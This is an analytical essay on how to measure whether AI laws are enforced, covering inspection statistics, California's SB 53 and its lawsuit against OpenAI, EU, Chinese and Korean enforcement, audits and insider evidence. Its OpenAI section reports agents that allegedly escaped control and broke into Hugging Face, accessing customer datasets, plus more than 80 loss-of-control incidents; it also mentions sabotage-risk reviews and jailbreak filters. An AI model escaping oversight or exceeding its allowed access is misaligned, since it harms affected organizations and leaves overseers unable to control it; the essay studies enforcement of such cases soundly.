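A regulator that has never fined anyone may be supervising companies that all comply, or it may never have checked. Regulators with the same rules and the same number of fines may therefore differ in how much they check and how well companies comply.

| Regulator | Model releases inspected | Breaches found | Breaches corrected | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
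| B | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 25 | 24 | 0 |

Regulators A, B, C and D have issued no fines, so they would look identical in a dataset that recorded only fines. We know nothing about compliance under A, and compliance is probably high under B. C finds many breaches and leaves most of them uncorrected, while D gets companies to fix nearly all of theirs, perhaps by issuing warnings.

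The number of inspections determines how much a clean record is worth. If a share *v* of releases break the rules, and a regulator inspects *n* of them at random and never misses a breach, then

Pr(no breaches found) = (1 − v)ⁿ

If 5 percent of releases break the rules, 60 inspections will find no violations only about 5 percent of the time (0.95⁶⁰). So B can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5 percent. Ten inspections would find no violations about 60 percent of the time, so a regulator with only ten could conclude little.

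Inspectors miss some breaches. If they notice a share *d* of those in the releases they inspect, *v* in the formula becomes *d* × *v*. A team that notices half of the breaches could have B's perfect record even if nearly 10 percent of releases broke the rules. This is a concern for AI because judging whether a company tested a model properly may take more expertise than a government office has.

Most regulators inspect where they expect trouble rather than at random, so they find more breaches per inspection, and the companies they supervise look worse than companies whose regulator inspects at random. Regulators that wait for complaints depend on people noticing a breach and knowing where to report it, so a low number of complaints doesn't mean that breaches are rare, as auditors found with New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

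There are very few frontier AI companies to inspect, so California could examine every large developer each year and choose at random which releases and commitments to check. SB 53 doesn't require this. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes an approach in which companies design their own safeguards and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. This is compatible with ARI's complaint about the lack of systematic verification, because government bodies can have that power without being required to check on a schedule.

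Companies sometimes comply with a rule before anyone enforces it. Since January 1, 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, noted that the state had not yet enforced it, but that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted disclosures. xAI instead sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. A coder who saw no fines and concluded that the law had no effect would be wrong about at least two companies. Their disclosures might still be too thin to satisfy the law, and checking that would require comparing them with the statute.

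### Strict laws and weak enforcement

Records of fines and inspections show how much a government enforces a law, which can be compared with how much the law demands on paper. *Enforcement Matters* (Kanbur and Ronconi, 2018) compares the strictness of labor laws across countries with how intensively governments enforce them. The two are negatively correlated, so countries with stricter laws tend to enforce them less. Ranking countries by their legal texts alone would therefore overestimate how well the strictest ones protect workers.

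This pattern has several possible explanations. Strict rules cost employers more, which gives employers more reason to resist them and officials more reason to overlook violations. Legislators may also be more willing to pass a demanding law if they expect nobody to apply it. Or weak enforcement may lead to strict laws, because governments that can't afford inspectors write harsh laws to compensate. We can't tell from a correlation which explanation is right, but any of them could apply to AI.

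One simple way to combine the two measures is to multiply them:

effective regulation = strictness × enforcement

Suppose Country A's AI law scores 0.9 for strictness and 0.2 for enforcement, while Country B's scores 0.5 and 0.6. Multiplying the scores gives A 0.18 and B 0.30, so B regulates more in practice although its law demands much less. The product makes sense only if zero means no strictness on one scale and no enforcement on the other. If zero enforcement instead marks the least active government in the sample, the formula would wrongly treat that country's law as having no force. Multiplying the scores also makes sense only if companies comply solely because of enforcement, which AB 2013 suggests is false. I'd rather see the two scores plotted against each other, with the product as an optional addition.

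The same reasoning applies to a single penalty. What a company can expect to pay for a breach is roughly

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of a penalty if detected × size of the penalty

Suppose California learned of 30 percent of SB 53 breaches and won the maximum $1 million penalty in half of those cases. The expected penalty per breach would be $150,000, or $1.5 million under the $10 million maximum in an earlier draft of the bill. If the state never learned of any breaches, the expected penalty would be zero under either maximum, so the size of the fine matters less when nobody checks for breaches.

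### California's case against OpenAI

California has gone further than most governments by suing an AI developer, OpenAI, over the safety of its testing. The case followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

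Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026), which announced the subpoena, says his office was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law. He sued on November 16, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. That is quick for a case of this kind. His office had spent about a year and a half on its earlier investigation of OpenAI's corporate restructuring.

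The suit's main accusations are that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about how safely it did so, and then obstructed the investigation. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

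These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the response of OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions. His point about other labs may well be true, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI broke its own policies.

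A coder needs to know which policy and clause the state means before entering that claim in an event dataset. An internal policy that nobody outside the company has seen can't mislead the public by itself. But if OpenAI told the public that it tested models under constant oversight while its staff were breaking an internal rule requiring it, the breach would be evidence that the public statement was false. Used this way, a law against deception can cover promises in blog posts and interviews as well as those in a formal safety framework.

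### Eighty incidents, 27 of them public

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both figures are right and describe the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents (27/80).

This figure is a rare direct estimate of how many incidents outsiders miss. Because it came from inside OpenAI, it includes incidents that capture-recapture could never detect. Public sources showed at most a third of the company's incidents.

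The estimate could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI may have used a broader definition of losing control when it answered investigators than when it published reports. But Bonta says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, so the full number may be higher. Losing control also doesn't necessarily break a commitment, so some of the 80 incidents may not have broken any.

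Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that OpenAI said on September 30 that it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organizations. This figure counts organizations rather than incidents. One incident can affect many organizations, and an incident that stays inside the company affects none, so subtracting 80 from 100 does not give a number of incidents that OpenAI hid from the state.

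The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told investigators. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and will continue to. A coder can record the subpoenas as served and OpenAI's compliance as disputed. A court order requiring the company to produce more would help settle the question.

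### Did California enforce its AI law?

The suit doesn't appear to rest on SB 53. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its civil code on public nuisance. A breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any unlawful business practice. But *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists the grounds as public nuisance, deception and unfairness. The unfairness claim is that OpenAI developed highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk.

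One reason may be that SB 53 covers less than its reputation suggests. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the Hugging Face incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Broadly, the law requires a report when a loss of control leads to injury or damage of certain kinds. If the state is right, OpenAI had no duty to report the incident under SB 53, and the commitment should be coded as untriggered. By the arithmetic of Brinks and colleagues, the law's ambition was low on this point, so there was no gap to close. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, says that Governor Newsom should have signed his broader original bill.

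In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring for serious incidents while developers are still training and testing their models, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. One expert quoted in the article thought that such rules might also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for compliance.

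The reporting threshold doesn't fully explain why the state hasn't brought an SB 53 claim, because the law also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The state could have alleged a breach of that duty, as the Midas Project did over OpenAI's missing risk tiers. Perhaps the relevant policies weren't part of the framework OpenAI designated under SB 53, or deception seemed easier to prove. The state may still bring an SB 53 claim.

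A coder should therefore keep two records, one for the AI law and one for whatever law the government actually used.

| Stage | SB 53 | Unfair competition and nuisance law |
|---|---|---|
| Authority named | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Complaints | Public allegations by the Midas Project | The Hugging Face incident, and later ones |
| Investigation | Neither confirmed nor denied | Announced in September 2026 |
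| Orders or penalties | None sought in the November suit | Sought, no ruling yet |
| Conduct changed | Large developers publish frameworks, but whether they follow them is often disputed | OpenAI reports new safeguards, most likely for other reasons |

California's suit against OpenAI probably would have happened without SB 53, since the state relied on much older laws. SB 53 would deserve partial credit if the state's evidence included documents that OpenAI published only because SB 53 required them. Researchers who gave it full credit would wrongly conclude that a new AI law had led to action against a major developer within a year. Looking only at SB 53 would also mislead them, because they would miss the suit and conclude that California had done nothing.

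The last row also needs care because OpenAI announced its changes before Bonta announced his investigation. On August 26, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Neither the investigation nor the suit can have caused this, although OpenAI may have expected legal trouble. Any changes a court orders would be much easier to attribute to enforcement.

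The choice of law also affects what the state can win. The maximum penalty under unfair competition law is $2,500 per violation by each defendant, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against both OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than half of one maximum SB 53 penalty. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. But the state's more important requests are for orders making OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. A dataset that measured enforcement in dollars could therefore miss the part of the case most likely to affect conduct.

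A count of fines also leaves out settlements. In October 2025, California Attorney General Bonta ended his investigation of OpenAI's restructuring by securing concessions. According to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), these ensure that OpenAI will use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritize safety. OpenAI paid no fine but agreed to specific duties with deadlines, including appointing a new director to its nonprofit board, which it did on time. This may be the clearest example so far of a government changing how an AI company is governed, and the state did it in its role overseeing a charity.

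Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but general law also lets private groups sue. Four days before the state's suit, four nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund, filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The complaint covers some of the same incidents as the state's suit, and others involving Anthropic's models. Researchers should record private suits separately from government enforcement, because a company that fears them may behave better even if the state does nothing.

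### The European Union

Interpreting the European Union's enforcement record depends largely on knowing when each duty and power takes effect. The AI Act gave member states until August 2, 2025, to name the national authorities that would enforce most of its rules, and many governments missed that deadline. Anyone can check this failure, which came at the earliest stage of enforcement, in official announcements.

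The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties of their providers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and issue fines. By early December 2026, it had held these powers for only four months. EU data protection law took effect in May 2018, and the first large fine against a technology company, €50 million against Google in France, came eight months later. A lack of fines by early December 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to act. The number of information requests it has sent and models it has evaluated would be better evidence.

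Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, so a coder who marked one of these models as noncompliant in 2026 would be applying a duty that wasn't yet due. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring and education, which were due to apply from August 2026. A delay like this belongs in the list of policy changes, along with the Commission's stated reason, that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

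### China and South Korea

China, by contrast, has taken many enforcement actions, but under rules that mostly concern things other than AI safety. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow interim measures, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, reported that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024. In June 2025, it said the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed more than 960,000 pieces of content.

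Those figures would put China far ahead of California or the EU on any count of penalties. But the campaign targeted problems like impersonation, unregistered services and unlabeled AI content, so its figures are little help in judging whether developers test their models for catastrophic risks. Researchers therefore need to match the actions to specific duties before comparing them across countries. The regulator also doesn't say how many products it inspected, so nobody can calculate how common breaches were. Campaigns also come in bursts, so a three-month sample could badly misrepresent the year.

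Registration before release also hides some enforcement, because a service that fails its assessment doesn't appear on the list. The government could be controlling releases tightly without issuing any fines for unsafe models, so the number of rejected applications would be a much better indicator of enforcement than the number of penalties.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It lets the Ministry of Science and ICT fine companies up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before issuing any fines. A lack of fines in 2026 would therefore reflect official policy, and would not show whether companies comply or whether the ministry is willing to punish them later. A coder should record the duties as in force and the penalties as suspended. Evidence from after the grace period will be more informative, especially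 if the ministry extends the period repeatedly. The low maximum fine is a separate weakness, because a large developer would pay almost nothing even if it were certain to be caught.

### Control without a licensing law

In 2026, the US government exercised control over which AI models companies could release, although no written rule required them to get its permission. This is close to the reverse of the worry so far, that governments write rules and don't enforce them.

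An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it imposed no licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

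A coder who looked only at events might record a strict licensing regime, even though the text contains no licensing. Subtracting practice from promise would then give a negative gap, as it does for overperformance. But it would be a mistake to call this overperformance, because no written standard exists for judging whether the interventions were good. The government may have stopped the release of something dangerous, but it could equally use the same power to favor one company over another, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

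The government had some legal basis for acting, since export controls are written law. As in California, officials used an existing law that legislators had not designed for the purpose. But California must persuade a judge in public before it can force OpenAI to change anything, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw its models first.

Researchers can measure a government's control over AI releases by recording, for each major release, whether the government delayed it, limited it or had it withdrawn, for how long, under what authority and for what stated reason. The share of releases affected would show how much control the government exercises. Researchers could then calculate what share of those interventions had a published legal basis, to see how much of that control rests on written rules.

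The administration's other main instrument is a set of voluntary safety commitments that companies signed in September. Duball describes them as nonbinding and reports that the companies promised more internal oversight and independent audits. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Coders can record this as a duty with named actors, an action and a date, but no stated penalty. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a company might reasonably doubt that it could ignore this duty without consequences.

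Any count of such interventions will be too low. The public knows that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but it wouldn't know if a company quietly agreed to postpone a model it hadn't announced. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders can't yet tell how often officials have made such requests.

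## Audits, field checks and insider evidence

Companies and governments wrote most of the evidence described so far, and they chose what to leave out. Researchers can learn more about actual conduct by searching for required documents as a member of the public would, questioning the people a rule applies to, inspecting a company's files or listening to its staff. Outsiders have rarely done this at the largest AI developers, so several of the best examples come from employers and government agencies.

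### A search for hiring audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year, post a summary of the results online and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for these summaries and notices in autumn 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The research team then checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct any errors.

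The team found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

Only 14 of the 267 employers had posted an audit, but the compliance rate could be higher than 5 percent because the law may not have covered them all. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they do any of these things, so two could use identical software and only one would need an audit. The share of covered employers that had posted an audit could be anywhere from 5 percent, if the law covered all 267, to 100 percent, if it covered only the 14. Even this range assumes that the law covered those 14, and one employer in the study published an audit while insisting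 that the law didn't apply to it.

*Null Compliance* lists seven possible explanations for an empty search. The right-hand column below applies the text of the law to each.

| Why a search might find nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
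| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Arguably, because the summary must be conspicuous |

Only 26 employers answered the team's emails, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. Two sent audits that the students had missed. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York City jobs to comply with the law. The law had changed that employer's conduct, but a search for its documents would have found nothing.

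The audits that employers did publish are probably not typical. Each one reports impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a tool selects members of one group by the rate for the most-selected group. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, if not most, score below that threshold. Some also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer might reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

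### Checking the city's own checks

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the auditors concluded the department had not designed or carried out an effective enforcement system.

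The department reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

If all 17 were real breaches, the department detected only one of them, or about 6 percent. At that rate, it could inspect 60 employers, 30 of them with one breach each, and still have about a 16 percent chance of finding nothing. The true detection rate may be higher, because a full investigation might clear some of the 17 potential violations.

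The 32 companies also weren't a random sample. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells bias audits and so have an interest in stricter enforcement, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the companies came from published research by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union on employers that had posted audits. The department had therefore reviewed employers that were at least trying to comply, and learned nothing from this exercise about those that had posted no audit.

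The auditors also called the city's 311 hotline, posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. Three-quarters of their calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department had received very few complaints, but because so many calls failed to reach it, the low number is not evidence of compliance.

The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, so it is unlikely to find much evidence of widespread noncompliance even if it exists. *Null Compliance* says the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so and rarely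 did. A coder should establish who is right, because lacking the power to investigate and rarely using it are different enforcement problems.

The department has since gained staff, money and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), and algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. A second audit with the same method could show whether these resources have improved its detection rate.

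Both parts of the Comptroller's method would suit AI safety laws. A state auditor could have independent specialists re-examine the safety frameworks and reports that California's Attorney General has already examined, then compare the two lists of problems. The auditor could also submit test reports through the channels that SB 53 provides for critical incidents and employee concerns. The agencies' leaders would need to agree to these tests in advance, because an emergency office should not receive a false alarm without warning.

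### Federal agencies and their AI duties

Missing public evidence is easier to interpret when a rule requires publication and it is clear who must comply. *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, by Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2022), examines such a case. They listed the duties that two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020 had given to federal agencies, and looked for public evidence that the agencies had carried out each one. They found such evidence for fewer than 40 percent of the duties. Of the agencies they examined, 88 percent had not published a required plan identifying their authority to regulate AI, and roughly half or more had not filed an inventory of their own AI uses.

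The 40 percent figure is a lower bound on compliance, since an agency can meet some requirements without announcing it. The missing plans and inventories are stronger evidence of a breach, though a few agencies may have been exempt or had nothing to list.

The study checked whether documents existed, not whether they were accurate. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the contents of the AI inventories. Of the 20 agencies that had reported AI uses, 15 had inventories with incomplete or inaccurate information. A coder who checked only for a published inventory would have recorded all 20 as compliant.

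New York City's government has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual list included a record number of tools. The increase could reflect better reporting, more tools or both, and only inspecting a sample of agencies would show which.

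### Asking firms what actually happened

Economists have compared rules with practice by asking the businesses that have to follow them. The World Bank's Doing Business project asked experts how long the law required a firm to spend on procedures such as getting a construction permit. Its Enterprise Surveys asked managers how long similar procedures had actually taken. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the two sources for construction permits, operating licenses and imports, and found that the legal times were a poor guide to what firms experienced.

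In *Deals versus Rules*, an earlier study of African firms, Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett (2010) found virtually no correlation between the legal measures and firms' reports. The gap between the two was larger where the formal burden was heavier. The researchers argue that demanding procedures leave more room for deals, in which a firm pays somebody to let it avoid the official burden.

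A short wait doesn't necessarily mean an efficient government. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues point out in *Doing business in a deals world* that officials may grant a clearance without carrying out the checks it requires. Surveys of this kind also miss firms that gave up or built without a permit, and those firms may have had the worst experiences.

Researchers could ask lawyers and testing specialists how long the steps in an AI company's safety framework should take, then ask the company's staff how long they took. The questions to staff should be about a particular case, such as "How many working days did your team have for the cyber tests on the last model you released?" Most people would find that easier to answer honestly than "Does your company follow its framework?" Suppose the specialists estimate that the tests should take ten days at each of two companies, and the median answer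 from staff is nine days at one and three at the other. The second company may have better tools, but researchers would investigate it first.

Some questions are risky to answer even anonymously. A technique called randomized response protects people by adding noise to their answers. Each person privately flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals little about any individual, but if *p* is the true share of people whose answer is yes, we expect

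share saying yes = 0.5 + 0.5 × p

If 120 of 200 employees say yes when asked whether they know of a required test that the company skipped, the estimate for *p* is 20 percent. This protection makes the estimate less precise, with a 95 percent range of about 6 to 34 percent, compared with 14 to 26 percent if the same people had answered a direct question honestly. The estimate is the share of employees who know of a skipped test. It can't show how many tests were skipped, because 40 people may all know about the same one.

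This design would work best for rules that apply to thousands of organizations, such as Local Law 144 or the EU's rules on high-risk uses of AI. There are only a dozen or so frontier developers, so researchers would have to survey many people inside each company, and a company could tell its staff not to take part.

### What a compliance review would examine

A company can show an outside reviewer far more than a survey would reveal. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that an independent party check whether a company follows its own framework. It distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks, so a company could pass either review and fail the other.

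A compliance reviewer could resolve several cases that outsiders can only code as unobserved.

| Commitment | What outsiders know | What a reviewer would ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model is much riskier | Whether an analysis appeared | The dated record of the determination |
| Google: run new evaluations after a material gain in performance | Google says it ran extra ones on Deep Think | The test logs and their dates |
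| OpenAI: halt development of a "Critical" model until safeguards are specified | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in one kind of training | Training logs and the security standard OpenAI applied |
| xAI: answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries | xAI gave no result for this test in the model card | The result |

The reviewer also needs to interview staff without their managers present, because documents may be incomplete. A log may show that a test took place but not that a manager cut it short. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes how Local Law 144 leaves auditors to decide how they get access to a hiring tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Employers can even exclude some historical data if they disclose that choice. Two audits of the same tool could therefore reach different results even if both auditors followed the rules.

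Giving reviewers wide access creates risks for the company. They could leak security plans or dangerous test results, and an unfavorable finding could damage the company's reputation. The company could reasonably have reviewers read the most sensitive files on its premises and redact technical details from the public report. The report should still list every commitment the reviewer examined, the outcome for each, and any commitments the reviewer could not examine. If the company publishes only its own summary, readers can't tell whether "no significant issues" covers the whole framework or a few easy clauses.

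Companies normally choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured this effect in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment with polluting plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone else recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

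The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new source of payment. Factory emissions are also easier to remeasure than the quality of a safety evaluation. Still, a central fund and occasional rechecks would be feasible for so few AI companies.

### Reviews so far

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. But one of the best-known published reviews mainly concerned adequacy rather than compliance. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company or its users. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low and recommended ways to strengthen the argument. METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. Its review is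 useful evidence about the sabotage risk, but it wasn't designed to check whether Anthropic had kept every promise in its framework.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy includes external review, with provisions on how to select reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews contain. Reviewers assess the company's Risk Reports, so here too they mainly check whether its reasoning about risk is sound.

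The largest test of outside auditing will come from the voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have accepted.

| Deadline | Commitment | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
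| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | If the company or the auditor confirms it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Not without internal documents |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Barely, because the company only promises to aim for it |

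None of these deadlines had arrived by early December 2026, so a coder should record all five as not yet due. A company could meet the second by signing a contract on December 31, since the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Stan also lists no duty to publish the results.

It is also unclear what the auditors will check. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the auditor will "monitor model safety", while the board committee will review compliance with the accord. Neither task necessarily includes the company's own safety framework, so an auditor might test models for a year without checking whether the company ran the evaluations it had promised.

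Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028, so a developer without one in 2027 will not violate the audit requirement.

### Passing an easy audit

An audit against a weak standard is easy to pass. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably approve Anthropic's framework for SB 53 because it requires so little. The problem already exists in practice under Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish their impact ratios but sets no minimum. An employer whose tool selects women half as often as men can comply fully by publishing that ratio, though other laws may still punish the discrimination.

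Publishing a bad ratio at least gives applicants and regulators something to act on, but an audit of a vague safety framework may not. Suppose 40 of a framework's 100 clauses are untestable and another 35 have not been triggered. The auditor checks the remaining 25 and finds one breach. The company could truthfully announce that its auditor found a single breach in a framework of 100 clauses, although the auditor tested only 25 of them.

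Auditors should therefore publish these counts with their verdict. They should also report separately on whether the rules are adequate, so that a company can't present compliance with its own weak rules as proof of safety. An audit against an easy standard still has some value. It can expose a company that fails to meet even that standard, and it gives outsiders a reliable account of what the company does, which they can compare with a better standard.

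### Questionnaires and whistleblowers

Companies can also answer questions directly, as five of the nine in the AI Safety Index did. A questionnaire can cover matters a company has never written about, and a specific false answer may have legal consequences. But the communications or legal staff who complete it may not know what happened in a particular test, and they can leave out whatever they prefer not to discuss. Refusals also limit what researchers can infer from the answers they receive. The 26 employers that replied about Local Law 144 were 7 percent of the sample, so researchers can't safely assume that the law didn't apply to most of the others.

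Whistleblowers can reveal breaches that companies leave out of their official answers. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model, but later confirmed that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

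Whistleblowers can still be wrong. An employee may see one team's work and not know that another team ran the missing test. People who speak out may be angry with the company, and those who stay silent may own shares in it or have signed an agreement not to criticize it. Coders should record whether a source saw the event, heard about it or supplied a document, and whether anyone with different interests confirmed it. In the Microsoft case, the best evidence was the company's reversal. An allegation without such confirmation should usually stay coded as disputed or unobserved, but it can help an auditor decide where to look.

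### An insider's account of pressure

Insiders can sometimes say what a company would have done without its policy, which is the hardest part of a policy's effect for outsiders to estimate. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy. He described the experience in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* when the company released version 3.0.

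Karnofsky believes that the old policy made Anthropic's models more resistant to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers prioritized a new kind of filter largely because of the policy, and teams across the company had a shared goal that somebody was responsible for meeting. He also recalls colleagues objecting to changes in the safeguards because the company would have to explain them in its next public report. His account is useful evidence that the policy had an effect, although he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

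Karnofsky's account of security is less flattering. Some staff thought the "ASL-3" standard required protection even against sophisticated employees with authorized access to the model's weights, while others thought it didn't. Karnofsky considers that level of protection unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic probably met the less demanding interpretation even without the limits on outgoing data that it had put so much work into. A compliance reviewer would have had to choose an interpretation before reaching a verdict.

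He is most critical of the old policy's effect on risk assessment. It would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone if the company declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, for more serious weapons risks or for automating AI research. This created the pressure he described to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, and he says there was similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He felt it himself, although he doesn't think it led to any unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund also note that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that models had crossed higher thresholds, which could have misled outsiders about the risk.

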